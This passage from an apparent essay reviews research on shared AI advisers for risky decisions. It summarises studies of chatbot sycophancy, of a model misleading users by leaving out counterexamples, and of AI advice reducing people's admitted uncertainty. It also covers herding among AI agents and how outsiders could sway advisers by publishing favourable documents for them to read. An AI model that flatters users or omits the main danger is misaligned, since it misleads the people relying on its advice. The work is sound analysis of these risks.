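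Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy directly. Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it, and was flattering in all 30 tasks. It still made people's choices more similar, apparently because it also told them things they had not considered. When they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the difference rose to 59 points and this effect mostly disappeared, but choices were not significantly further apart than with no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further towards their initial leaning. They also compared it with 54 other models and found it about as sycophantic as the average, with no clear trend over time.

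This is reassuring, but the participants had no stake in a project of their own. A scientist who has spent years on a virus will describe a decision about it to an assistant differently from someone deciding how to split a small sum. *SWAY* (2026) reviews research that found models are more sycophantic when users make statements than when they ask questions, and also when users write in the first person. "I think we should publish this" is therefore likely to get a more agreeable reply than "Should a laboratory publish this?"

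An adviser can mislead without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of a GPT model. The model's examples were correct and tended to fit the user's current guess, but they left out cases that would have shown the guess to be too narrow. Users' confidence rose by 5.4 points on average. An adviser on a proposed release could mislead in the same way by listing the benefits accurately and omitting the main danger.

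Advice can also remove the doubt that makes people hold back. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice that was often wrong made people about 16 percentage points less likely to withhold judgement. This effect was similar whether or not people were paid for correct answers. Their accuracy fell by about 18 points, yet their confidence rose sharply.

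It is unclear whether competition will make assistants more flattering. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found that 1,000 participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions and trusted them more. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. People may like an assistant that agrees with them but dislike obvious flattery. If so, companies would benefit from making agreement subtle.

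### What a shared adviser could do well

Actors who consult the same AI system could learn from it that others have considered the same step and declined, which none of them could learn alone. Suppose good and bad initiatives are equally common, as in the earlier model, and an actor's estimate is +1, which makes its best guess at the true value 0.5. If the actor learns that one other actor, with independent errors, declined because its estimate was below zero, that best guess falls to 0.06. After a second such refusal it falls to −0.21, and the actor should hold back. Refusals from people who had all relied on the same assistant would be weaker evidence.

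To warn users that others had held back from the same initiative, a shared AI adviser would have to recognise when two users were describing the same initiative and keep a record of what they had told it. For dangerous discoveries, that record would be worth stealing. A laboratory warned only that three others had declined to publish a method would still learn that the method probably worked. The warning is therefore safest for actors who already know the step is possible.

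The system could also pool estimates without spreading the details, by collecting a number or a vote from each laboratory and returning only the verdict. This would avoid part of a problem that Bostrom and colleagues raise, which is that the disputed initiative may itself be the sharing of information. The laboratories would still have to trust whoever ran the system. Language models already do a milder version of this. *Who Does What?*, a survey of the roles people give them, describes models that help groups find statements their members can agree on. Such agreement is not always sincere. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people in groups with many AI agents adopted shared descriptions that they said they agreed with less.

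When actors cannot hold a vote, an AI adviser might predict how one would go. This could help because actors who imagine the vote themselves tend to assume that others share their view. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites research in which models reproduced the spread of human answers to many opinion surveys surprisingly well. Predicting how twenty governments would judge a technology that nobody has used is much harder, and a mistaken prediction would mislead every actor who consulted the adviser.

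### Suppliers, manipulation and ignored advice

Whoever controls a shared adviser can change many decisions at once. If five nations relied entirely on one system, an update that made its estimates one standard deviation too favourable would raise the chance of a release from 15.9 to 50 per cent. The supplier might not notice the error, or might have a commercial interest in the programme. Using several suppliers protects against a fault or a bribe at one company, but not against mistakes that all the companies' models learned from similar data.

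Outsiders could also manipulate the advice through the documents that models read. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), language models rated investments based on financial analysts' reports. Their ratings matched the analyst's far more often when the report included the analyst's rating, and many models then agreed with the analyst more than 90 per cent of the time on average. A company that wanted approval for a release could publish favourable assessments for AI advisers around the world to find.

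Models that see one another's conclusions may be especially easy to sway. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares groups of AI agents that saw earlier recommendations with people who saw how often others had downloaded a song. The agents departed from their independent judgements about nine times as much as people did under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. GPT-5 also came close to the human level under strong influence. The results still suggest that an AI adviser, like a person, should form its own estimate before learning what other actors decided.

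Good advice may also have no effect. Berger and colleagues note that people often ignore accurate AI advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice. Distrust of machines may not be the main reason, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) uses earlier data to show that people revise their beliefs by similar amounts whether advice is labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

An actor who dislikes one system's answer can ask another. If a nation consults three advisers with independent errors and goes ahead when any of them approves, its chance of going ahead with the −1 programme rises from 15.9 to 40.4 per cent. If the advisers' errors are as closely correlated as those of Spiro's three models, it rises only to 26.5 per cent. Similarity between models makes a vote among them less useful, but it also makes it harder to get approval by asking one after another.
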